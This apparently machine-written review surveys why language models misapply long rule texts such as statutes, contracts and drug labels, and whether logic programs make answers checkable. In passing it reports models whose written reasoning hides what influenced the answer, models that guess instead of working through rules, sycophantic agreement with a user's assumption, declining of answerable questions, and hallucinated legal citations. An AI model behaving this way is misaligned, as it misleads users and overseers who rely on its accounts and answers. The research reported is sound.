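# Language models and long rule texts: why direct answers are unreliable, and whether symbolic context makes them checkable

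## Rule texts, exceptions and what symbolic context means

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text one fragment at a time. People now ask these models questions that written rules already settle, such as whether a parent can claim a child as a dependent, what an airline charges for a third bag, or whether a patient with weak kidneys may take a certain drug. A rule text is a document whose provisions decide such cases, typically a statute, company policy or clinical guideline. Models answer these questions fluently, but they often pick the wrong provision, miss an exception or miscalculate.

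One proposed remedy is symbolic context, a structured version of the rules and facts that replaces or accompanies the prose. It may be a graph of relations between concepts, or a set of formal if-then rules that a conventional program can run. Researchers who propose it hope to make answers more accurate and to let people check them, but a system can do one without the other.

### The task and the ordinary way of doing it

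The task takes a rule text, the facts of a case, and a claim whose truth is in question. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls these the guidelines, scenario and hypothesis. The output is one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the claim must be true if the rules and facts are true, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" means that the rules and facts don't determine whether it is true. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) sets this task on 607 non-disclosure agreements and also asks for the sentences that justify each label. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduces SARA, a set of cases on simplified sections of the US tax code. In 276 of the cases the question is whether a provision applies, and in another 100 the answer is a number, the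 amount of tax a person owes.

Holzenberger and colleagues point out that reading law differs from most machine reading. A model can pick up ordinary knowledge from statistical patterns across many documents, but much of what decides a case appears in the law exactly once. That one passage may also be incomplete, because sections of the tax code typically open with a general rule and then list exceptions. Contracts do the same. A clause may forbid the recipient of confidential information to disclose it to anyone, then except the recipient's employees, which reverses the answer for employees. In the contracts that Koreeda and Manning examined for this feature, such an exception was in the same sentence or list item in 12% of the pairings of a contract with a claim. In a further 7% it was elsewhere in the document, sometimes pages away, and 44% of the contracts had at least one such distant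 exception.

The simplest way to use a model here is direct prompting, which means giving it the rule text and the case in ordinary language and taking the answer it writes. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, did this by pasting all the statute sections, the facts and the question into one prompt. A common refinement is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so a reader can inspect them. But the steps may not support the answer. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, recorded a case where GPT-4 wrote that the premises contained no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, and then labelled the statement false when it should have called it uncertain.

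The other refinement is retrieval, in which a search step selects passages from the rule text and the model receives only those. Retrieval shortens the prompt, but it can miss exceptions that are far from the rule they modify. If the search finds the ban on disclosure but misses the exception for employees ten pages later, the model may interpret its passages correctly and still answer wrongly.

### An invented example

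Take an invented guideline for an invented drug, zelmorin. Doctors should offer zelmorin to adults with gout. They should not offer it to patients with poor kidney function. A patient with poor kidney function may have it after all if a kidney specialist supervises the treatment. Written formally, the guideline comes to three rules and a ranking:

```
default:     recommend(X)      if gout(X)
kidney:      not recommend(X)  if gout(X) and poor_kidneys(X)
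specialist:  recommend(X)      if gout(X) and poor_kidneys(X)
                                  and supervised(X)

priority:    specialist > kidney > default
```

Suppose we know only that a patient, Ana, is an adult with gout. The default rule applies and no other rule opposes it, so the guideline recommends the drug. Then a blood test shows poor kidney function. The default rule still applies, but now the kidney rule does too, and their conclusions conflict. The kidney rule ranks higher, so the guideline no longer recommends the drug. Later, a kidney specialist takes over Ana's treatment. Now all three rules apply, and the specialist rule ranks highest, so the guideline recommends the drug again. Each answer was right for the facts known at the time.

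In this notation, `gout`, `poor_kidneys`, `supervised` and `recommend` are predicates (named properties or relations), `X` is a variable that stands for any patient, and `gout(ana)` is a fact. A set of such facts and rules is a logic program. A user queries it by asking whether `recommend(ana)` holds, and a conventional program called a solver works out the answer. The solver can also keep a derivation, which is a record of the rules and facts that led to the conclusion. For Ana's last visit, that record would list the specialist rule and the three facts it needed.

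Rules like the first two are defeasible, meaning they hold by default but not when an exception applies. Deductive logic, by contrast, is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In Ana's case, one added fact removed a conclusion and another restored it, so entailment here always means entailment given the ranking and the facts so far.

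The ranking in the example comes from specificity. Gout patients with poor kidneys are a narrower group than gout patients, so the narrower rule overrides the broader one. Lawyers also use other principles, under which the later law or the law of higher rank prevails. *A Logic for Statutes* (Lawsky, 2018) argues that at least some reasoning with the US tax code is defeasible even after lawyers have settled what its terms mean, and that default logic, a formal system for rules with exceptions, models it better than standard logic does. A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a real provision with the same structure as the zelmorin guideline: interest payments are deductible unless they are personal, but personal interest payments are still deductible if they are mortgage payments.

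Prolog, the programming language behind many legal logic programs, has no built-in ranking of this kind. The usual solution is to write the exception into the default rule as a condition:

```
recommend(X)  if gout(X) and not blocked(X)
blocked(X)    if poor_kidneys(X) and not supervised(X)
```

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) uses this pattern for section 11 of the act, which makes certain people citizens unless a bar applies, and the bar has its own exception. A Prolog engine works backwards from the query. To prove `recommend(ana)`, it must prove `gout(ana)` and then try to prove `blocked(ana)`. If every attempt to prove `blocked(ana)` fails, it treats "not blocked" as true. This is called negation as failure, and it relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false.

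Under this assumption, the Prolog program recommends zelmorin if nobody has tested Ana's kidneys. A cautious doctor would want the test first, and "neutral" might be the better label. Prover9, which works in ordinary first-order logic, makes no closed-world assumption and leaves a claim uncertain when neither the claim nor its negation follows. Z3, a solver from Microsoft, checks whether a set of constraints, including arithmetic ones, can all hold together. So whoever formalizes the guideline also decides, perhaps without noticing, how the program treats a gap in the patient's record.

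Drafters can miss such consequences too. The British Nationality Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Sergot and colleagues asked what happens if the parents later turn up and neither qualified. The earlier conclusion would have to be withdrawn, but they found no provision in the act for withdrawing it.

Formalization translates prose into a language with exact meaning, and a faithful formalization means what the source text means. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) define this precisely in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. The formula should hold exactly when the original sentence is true, given the meanings the translator assigns to the symbols and any background assumptions. The translator has to supply those meanings because a solver would treat `poor_kidneys`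 the same way if it were named `p2`. The choice of predicates also limits what a program can express. For example, a yes-or-no `poor_kidneys` cannot represent a guideline that sets different doses at different levels of kidney function. Brunello and colleagues also warn that wrong formulas can yield right answers. Without its specialist rule, the zelmorin program would still be correct for every patient with healthy kidneys, and a test set with few supervised patients might never reveal the error.

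### From hand-written rules to machine translation

The best-known early attempt to run a statute as a program came from Imperial College London. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues estimated the complete act at about 500 rules. Their system asked the user for facts and, on request, showed the rule behind each conclusion. They argued that statutes largely avoid the main bottleneck of other expert systems, extracting knowledge from experts, because the law is already written down. The hard part was revising the rules. One late section allowed a child to become legitimate when its parents married, so "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it. They wrote that once the program had hundreds of rules, it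 was largely a matter of luck whether a change was easy. In April 1986 Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues started on British welfare law, which ran to some 600 pages across an act and ten sets of regulations. They reported in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* that nobody had a clear idea how long such a job would take. Later, Holzenberger and colleagues wrote Prolog by hand that answered every SARA case correctly, but they still listed the need for domain experts and the catastrophic effect of small mistakes among its limitations.

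Automatic translation was the obvious solution, and *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing*, by Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues, had envisaged a pipeline that would parse tax provisions into default logic. In 2023 two groups used general-purpose language models for the translation. In *Logic-LM*, by Pan, Albalak and colleagues, a model writes the problem in a formal language, a solver computes the answer, and the model uses the solver's error messages to make repairs. Over five sets of logic problems, this improved on plain prompting by 39.2% on average and on chain of thought by 18.4%. Olausson and colleagues had the model translate each problem ten times, ran the theorem prover Prover9 on the results and took a majority vote. With GPT-4 the method scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, whose short sentences are computer-generated, about 26 points above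 chain of thought. On FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in natural English, it scored 72.5% against 75.3% for chain of thought, a difference well within chance. One cause of error was that translations left out knowledge a human reader supplies without thinking. Given a rule about any person who reads a book, and the premise that Harry read *Walden*, the model's translation omitted the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. Statutes and guidelines also rely on such unstated knowledge, which makes them closer to FOLIO than to ProofWriter, so the large gain on ProofWriter is weak evidence of how well the method would work on them. These results are for 2023 models, and current models are far stronger at both translation and direct reasoning.

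### Three uses of a formal representation

A formal version of the rules can be material that a model reads, a program that outputs the answer, or a test for an answer that a model has already written. The zelmorin rules could be used in any of these ways, and each allows different errors.

When the model reads the formal version, it still writes the answer itself. LOGicalThought works this way, with a graph and a logic program in the prompt. Compact, explicit rules may be easier to apply than pages of prose, but nothing forces the model to apply them. It could read all three zelmorin rules and overlook the ranking. Olausson and colleagues had models write out the formulas and then answer without a solver, and accuracy was no better than when the models answered directly. This is limited evidence against formal notation as an aid to a model's own reasoning, because the models were StarCoder+,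 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they worked from their own formulas, which no solver had screened for errors.

When the program's output is the answer, the model does no deduction. Jurayj and colleagues had models translate the tax statutes and a taxpayer's facts into a Prolog program, and took whatever figure the program computed. If the program failed to run or had not finished after ten seconds, they counted the case as unanswered. The method therefore abstains automatically when a program has broken syntax, but a program that runs on a misread rule can return a wrong figure with no sign of error. In another version of the experiment, people wrote the statute rules beforehand and the model translated only the taxpayer's facts, which removes one source of misreading but requires coding the rules by hand.

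The idea of testing an existing answer predates language models. Bench-Capon and colleagues described a system that would supervise a clerk assessing a benefit claim, "looking over the shoulder of the user". The system would treat the rules as constraints on the clerk's assessment, point out any conflict and leave the clerk to resolve it. If a chatbot takes the clerk's place, its reply that Ana should not take zelmorin becomes the formal claim `not recommend(ana)`, and a solver determines whether the rules and facts entail it, contradict it or leave it open. The chatbot can still answer in ordinary prose, but checking it requires a faithful translation of the reply as well as of the rules and facts, and a reply such as "probably best avoided for now" has no obvious translation.

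## How length, number of rules and exceptions degrade direct answers

Translating a rule text into formal rules is worth the effort only if direct prompting goes wrong often enough. Language models make more errors on long rule texts than on short ones. Besides having more words, long texts tend to have more passages irrelevant to the case, more rules to combine, and more text between a rule and its exceptions. Shortening the prompt would fix errors caused by length alone, but it doesn't help with a rule that has three layers of exceptions. The most useful experiments therefore change one of these factors and keep the others fixed.

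### Length and distracting text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length alone by adding padding to short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They put the facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. (A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of a word.) To check that the model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to copy them out exactly. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

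That padding consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. When the researchers used blank space instead, accuracy still fell, though generally by less. They then masked the padding, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which were now farther apart. Llama's score on the programming problems dropped from 57.3% to 7.3%. Du and colleagues link the loss to a bias towards certain positions in the input, which models acquire in training.

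Larger models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in the prompt, GPT-4o still added up numbers perfectly but lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. Claude was an exception on the general-knowledge problems, where its score fell 67.6 points from 82.2%. All of these models are now old. The same experiments also suggest a simple remedy, which is to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy in a fresh prompt. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics. The remedy works only if the copy is complete, which for a rule text means including the exceptions.

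Real documents contain text that looks relevant but isn't, and such text lowers accuracy more than blank space does. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave flagship models from six companies 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it held the full set. Every model was less accurate with the full set. The drop ranged from about 4 points for GPT-5.6-sol (82.9% to 78.9%) to about 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.2% to 67.5%). Claude Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%.

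These models worked as agents that searched the folder with tools, so a wrong answer may mean that the model never opened the right file. In the full folder, Fable 5 had to give 55% of its answers after its search budget ran out. Of those, 72% were correct, compared with 87% of the answers it gave before the budget ran out. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also reports that some conclusions depend on how the grading program matches answers. Still, the results point in the same direction for all six models, which are recent.

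### Provisions scattered across a document

A tax question may depend on a definition in one section, a general rule in another and a limit in a third. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) measured how much this scattering matters. They collected 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question they marked the passages the answer depends on, which typically made up less than 1% of the text. They defined dispersion as the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last relevant passages. They also measured reasoning depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

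Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, received the full documents. As the documents got longer, scores fell sharply on questions with widely scattered evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. Each property of a question had only a modest effect by itself. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task lowered the predicted score by 1.1 points for evidence dispersion and 1.6 points for reasoning depth. But the effects add up, and questions that were moderately high on several properties were harder than questions that were extreme on one. These are correlations across existing questions, so something else about the scattered questions may explain part of the difference.

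Other evidence on distance is mixed. In *DocScope* (2026), accuracy dropped substantially as the gaps between relevant pages widened. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), moving two relevant documents from one to five places apart typically changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. Accuracy depended instead on where each document was in the prompt. If one was in a region that the model used poorly, accuracy fell towards the level for that region, however well placed the other was. The findings may be compatible, since passages that are far apart are more likely to include one in a bad position. Under either explanation, distant exceptions like those Koreeda and Manning found in many contracts could reduce accuracy.

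### RELIC: many rules in a short prompt

Rules can be hard to apply even when they fit on a few pages. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, show this with a task that has no legal content at all. The model gets a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and one string. It must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. Here is a tiny grammar of the kind they use:

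```
S -> A B        C -> 't43'
A -> C D        D -> 't51'
B -> E F        E -> 't66'
                F -> 't72'
```

You start with S and keep replacing symbols until only the quoted ones are left. S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and so on, which yields `t43 t51 t66 t72`. This is the only string the grammar can produce, so the right answer for `t51 t43 t66 t72` is no. In a larger grammar, a symbol may have dozens of possible replacements, and a string can be split in many places. The model has to search for a combination of rules that works, and the order of the list doesn't show which rules are needed.

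The task suits an experiment because researchers can vary its difficulty by changing the number of rules and the length of the string. A program generates new grammars at random, so a model has almost certainly never seen them, and a conventional parser determines the right answer. Computer scientists also know roughly how much work the task requires. The standard method takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes eight times the work. A model that writes out its reasoning could in principle do this work, but only if it writes much more for longer strings.

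Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. They ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The best of these, o3, scored 70.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Three small open models did no better than chance.

Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, so they could interpret the question correctly. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of rules, and near 500 rules every model was at chance or below. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, with the steepest drop between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. On long strings, some models gave mostly one answer. GPT-4.1-nano answered yes to almost every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 tended to answer no at all lengths. The strings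 that should have been rejected were random sequences, which are easier to reject than strings that almost fit the grammar.

Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify each of the GPT-4.1 models' responses as a full derivation or a guess from surface features, such as the length of the string. GPT-5's classifications matched those of human readers on 83% of a test sample. The models often worked through the rules on short strings, but increasingly guessed as strings got longer. Their responses also peaked in length early, at around a tenth of the allowed maximum, and then got shorter. The researchers call this "quiet quitting".

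OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the evidence for these two models is indirect. They also produced less text as the strings got longer, although the standard method would have required far more. It is reasonable to infer that they had stopped working through the rules. It is plausible that they were guessing in the same way as the GPT-4.1 models, but nobody outside OpenAI could see whether they were.

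How far the RELIC results apply to law is debatable. Sergot and colleagues estimated the whole British Nationality Act at about 500 rules, so the sizes are comparable, but a nationality case needs only a few of those rules, and headings and cross-references help a reader find them. A RELIC problem requires a much larger share of its rules. The results do show that room for a million tokens does not guarantee that a model can handle any set of a few hundred rules, because the RELIC prompts were short and contained no irrelevant documents.

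Studies of instruction following also find limits on how many rules models can follow, though with an easier kind of rule. IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov (2026) summarizes in *Instruction Capacity*, asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models with 10 to 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that with 80 rules, practically no answer from any of five models obeyed all of them. The error rate on each rule can still be low, since a model that follows each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 in only about 9% of its answers. Most of a statute doesn't apply to a given case, but if a case depends on ten provisions, the model must apply all ten correctly, so small error rates still compound.

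### Exceptions

Exceptions add another difficulty because the model has to reach a conclusion and then retract it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can apply content policies to conversations. When the rules were independent, most errors came from misjudging whether an ordinary rule applied. When rules interacted, exceptions became the main source of error for most models. Models often applied an exception wrongly because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition and they missed the context that ruled it out.

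Models can also fail to apply an exception that does hold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) invented a law on certifying spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Those aged 60 or older are exempt, except for orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right, and every error was a wrongful rejection. It rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently treating the experience exemption as if it depended on age. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

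A month later, most of these errors were gone. Under the same model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. GPT-5.4 had already been perfect in March. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues conclude that an accuracy figure can go out of date without notice, which seems right, although most of the changes here were improvements. They work for a company that sells a rule engine, and they scored the models against the company's own encoding of the rules.

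In this test the exceptions stood right next to the rule, so it measures nesting and not distance. An experiment on idioms comes closer to testing distance. In *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026), a prompt ended with a sentence saying, for example, that Riley spilled the beans, followed by a question about what happened. The sentence usually means that Riley revealed a secret, but a passage at the start of the prompt, up to 128,000 tokens earlier, might have set the scene in a warehouse full of beans. That passage reverses the default reading, much as a distant exception reverses a rule.

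When asked directly, all eight models could identify the earlier scene in at least 98.9% of the cases where it should have changed their reading. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified it in 98.9% of those cases but changed its reading in only 80.6%. Other models showed a smaller gap or none, and five of the eight ran with extended reasoning switched off. Still, a model that can quote an exception on request may not apply it when nobody mentions it. A model could likewise fail to apply a definition on a statute's first page that gives an everyday word like "child" an unusual meaning.

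### Learning a new rule system from the prompt

Real work combines these difficulties. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 bodies of material that models could not have learned in training, including the laws of fictional countries, new game rules and manuals for invented products. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on this material. Without it, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the full material in the prompt, ten leading models of the time averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

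These scores are low partly because the grading is strict. An answer must meet every criterion for its task, about 17 on average, and the criteria cover format and completeness as well as correctness. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only about a quarter of the tasks if its errors were independent. In one task, a user wanted an urgent drone delivery and asked for a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative omitted a mandatory request for airspace clearance. The answer met two of the four criteria and failed the task, a grade that people who apply rules professionally might consider fair.

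Tasks that required finding and applying explicit legal provisions were easier than most, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of them. Legal advice, which also requires judgment about facts and parties, was harder. Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could contain several types. Stronger models ignored the material less often than weaker ones. But at least 60% of the failed answers from every model misapplied something in the material, so stronger models missed fewer rules without applying them much more reliably. Scores also fell as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on inputs over 120,000 tokens than on inputs under 15,000.

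The models in that comparison date from 2025. A follow-up, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), tested twelve methods for making better use of the same material and found limited gains over putting everything in the prompt.

### What newer models have fixed

Finding one passage in a long text is close to solved. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), models had to answer correctly and identify the evidence. When the answer depended on one passage, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length up to a million characters. At a million characters, GPT-5 scored 94% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 81%. Even the models that did very well on this task lost more accuracy when they had to combine several passages. Short chains of exceptions have also become much easier for models, as the improvement on the spacecraft law shows.

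Long chains of steps remain a weakness, especially for models that answer without reasoning first. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had to link facts given in the prompt, with reasoning switched off. They were right at least 94% of the time with chains of up to three facts. With six, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two were at chance. Reasoning helps, but the flagship models that Sánchez tested could reason and search, and in the full folder they still answered only 38% to 71% of the five-step questions correctly, compared with 92% to 100% of the two-step questions. There were only seven five-step questions, so the percentages for them are imprecise.

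So by late 2026 the typical failure had changed. A strong model given a rule and a nearby exception will usually get the case right. It is less reliable when the answer depends on several provisions from different places and the surrounding text is full of similar provisions. RELIC's scores come from models of early 2025, so they don't measure what current models can do with a grammar.

### Why retrieval is only a partial remedy

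Retrieving only the relevant provisions can reduce any harm from irrelevant text, but the search may miss an exception located far from the rule it modifies. The model then can't apply that exception, and the retrieved passages may contain no sign that it is missing.

Missing definitions also make direct answers less reliable. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra on contract passages that used a term defined elsewhere in the contract. Adding the definition corrected more answers than it made wrong, but about half of the original errors remained, so better retrieval would have fixed only some of them. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether a definition was missing, so asking it whether it needs more text is not a reliable fix.

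Commercial legal research tools use retrieval, and their makers have advertised it as a protection against invented answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote more than 200 legal questions, preregistered the study, and graded by hand the answers of Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, and Westlaw's had the highest rate. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

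Retrieval clearly helped, but it left a large error rate. In one example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The older decision is real and relevant, but its text doesn't show that a later court rejected it. The percentages describe products from 2024, and the tools and the models behind them have changed since.

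### What a written chain of thought shows

A user who distrusts an answer can ask the model to show its steps, which catches some errors. In one of the RELIC transcripts, a small DeepSeek model checked whether the string contained the symbol `t27`, found that it did not, and answered no. The answer was correct, but anyone who read the steps could see that the model had been right by luck, because `t27` appeared nowhere in the grammar and its absence from the string was irrelevant.

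Other errors leave no trace in the text. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, by producing likely text, and the explanation need not include what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

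Petty and colleagues consider this a small risk in their own experiments, since earlier work found unfaithful explanations mainly where the prompt or training pushed the model towards an answer, and their prompts did not do this. But ordinary questions about rules often hint at an answer. If someone writes "I'm pretty sure I can claim my mother as a dependent", the model may agree and then cite provisions that support the claim.

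The written steps can still be useful if they are complete, because a valid argument from the right provisions establishes its conclusion however the model arrived at it. But to find an exception that the model left out, the reader has to search the rule text itself.

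## Drug labels and clinical guidelines questioned directly

A drug label may give the usual dose in one section and a lower dose for patients with weak kidneys in another. An answer that omits the lower dose will be right for most patients but dangerous for those with weak kidneys, and a busy doctor is unlikely to read the whole label to check it.

### A test made with drug assessors

Prescription drug labels in the United States are long legal documents that cover a drug's uses, doses, risks and interactions. Assessors at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) study them when a company applies to sell a generic version of a drug. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), developed with FDA assessors, tests how well language models answer questions about these labels. It has 17,223 questions on 700 labels, which average about 7,700 tokens.

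More than half of the questions are factual, meaning that a single section of the label answers them. One asks for the recommended starting dose of WAKIX for adults, which is 8.9 mg once daily. Another 3,400 are multi-hop questions, which require two sections. Some are artificial, such as one that compares the peak blood level after a dose of dextroamphetamine with the strength of the liquid in the bottle. The remaining 3,935 are refusal questions, which the label doesn't answer, so the model should decline.

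GPT-4o-mini drafted questions and reference answers from selected passages, with templates for some of the factual questions. To make each refusal question, a program checked that a medical term was absent from the label, then inserted it into a stock question. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 questions for relevance, and any two of them agreed 88% of the time. They favored questions that affect a drug's use, such as how food changes its absorption, over questions such as whether it causes cancer in mice. The reviewers did not check most of the test's questions. Instead, a model applied their criteria to the ones they had not rated. On the 50 rated questions, the model kept nearly all those the reviewers wanted, but the reviewers would have dropped about a quarter of those it kept. Further automatic filters removed questions with unsupported answers.

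Xiong and colleagues asked ten models the questions in three settings. In the open-book setting, the model received the whole label, had to cite the passages it relied on, and could reply that the label did not contain the answer. In the closed-book setting, it received only the question. In the third setting, it received only the passages the question was based on. Another model compared each answer with the reference answer. The table shows seven of the ten models, which date from 2024 to early 2026. Figures are percentages. In each pair, the first figure is for factual questions and the second is for multi-hop questions.

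| Model | Correct, whole label | Correct, no label | Correct, relevant passages only | Answerable questions declined (whole label) | Refusal questions answered (whole label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 / 43 | 37 / 39 | 79 / 73 | 11 / 17 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 / 37 | 26 / 27 | 78 / 65 | 17 / 34 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 / 42 | 29 / 45 | 82 / 81 | 21 / 37 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55 / 46 | 34 / 52 | 81 / 81 | 20 / 31 | 0.7 |
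| GPT-4o-mini | 51 / 46 | 24 / 44 | 81 / 82 | 20 / 33 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 / 47 | 19 / 37 | 79 / 80 | 17 / 21 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 78 / 67 | 13 / 18 | 2.2 |

Without the label, the ten models averaged 22% on factual questions and 34% on multi-hop ones, so they had not memorized most of what the labels contain. The averages rose to 53% and 40% when the models were given the whole label, and to 79% and 74% when they were given only the relevant passages.

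Length is one likely cause of the gap between the whole label and the passages, since factual accuracy was clearly lower on longer labels. But the instructions also differed. Only the whole-label prompt let the models decline to answer, and they declined 17% of the factual questions and 28% of the multi-hop questions that they should have answered. The gaps were 27 and 34 points, so much of the loss may come from models declining, whether from caution or because they missed the passage, and less of it from misreading. This would also help explain why GPT-5.1 did better on multi-hop questions without the label than with it.

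The grading probably makes the models look worse than they are. With the relevant passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored within two points of Claude Opus 4.6 on factual questions. When such different models score nearly the same, many of the remaining errors probably come from the questions or the grading. In a check of 19 factual answers, the grading model rejected every answer that human annotators rejected, but also a third of those they accepted. It is instructed to count a dose as an error if the reference answer doesn't include it. A more complete reply, which gave the WAKIX starting dose and the label's instruction to raise it to at most 17.8 mg after a week, could therefore be marked wrong.

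### Retrieval or the whole guideline

Retrieval would shorten the input, but the best search method Xiong and colleagues tried returned only about three quarters of the evidence for factual questions in its top five passages.

In *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues compared retrieval with whole-document prompting on a guideline for treating concussion in children. They asked GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, 52 questions and gave it either the whole guideline or the three or five recommendations that a search ranked highest. The model had to list the recommendations it used. The researchers measured recall (the share of required recommendations that it cited) and precision (the share of its citations that were required).

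With the whole guideline, precision and recall were both 100%. With three retrieved recommendations, precision was still 100% but recall was only 36%, so the answers were relevant but left out most of what they needed. With five, recall rose to 47% and precision fell to 79%. The median time per answer was about 25 seconds with retrieval, compared with 45 with the whole guideline.

Part of this result follows from how few recommendations the model received. If a question needs eight and the model receives three, recall cannot exceed 38%. A search that returned more passages for broad questions would have done better. The perfect score also warrants some caution. Two clinicians had earlier reviewed answers from a development version of the chatbot, each taking different questions, and named recommendations that were missing or did not apply. Issaoui and colleagues used these reviews to correct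 the old answers' citations, which then served as the reference. If an old answer and its reviewer both missed a recommendation, the reference lacks it. The measure also doesn't detect when a model cites the right recommendation but misstates its conditions.

A larger study shows that supplying whole guidelines also has a drawback. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Gemini models on 3,200 patient scenarios generated from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A grading model judged whether each answer matched the guidance or was an acceptable alternative. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest model tested, met this standard in 83.1% of cases from memory and 96.2% with the right structured excerpt in the prompt. Every model did better with the excerpt than with the full text on the same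 condition, which also covers other kinds of patients and stages of treatment.

The treatment excerpts were decision trees, a form of symbolic context, but they were also much shorter than the full text, and the researchers had generated the scenarios from the same extracted records. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the structure. Finding the right guideline was also difficult when the patient had no diagnosis yet. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five guidelines by title, it included the right one in only 56% of those scenarios, compared with 97% of treatment scenarios.

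### Patient records, reasoning and memorized knowledge

Patient records contain the facts of a case rather than rules, but models face a similar problem reading them. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Qwen2.5 family on hospital records of up to about 130,000 tokens. To see how much the models' answers depended on reading the notes, they also asked the questions with the relevant notes removed and with no notes at all.

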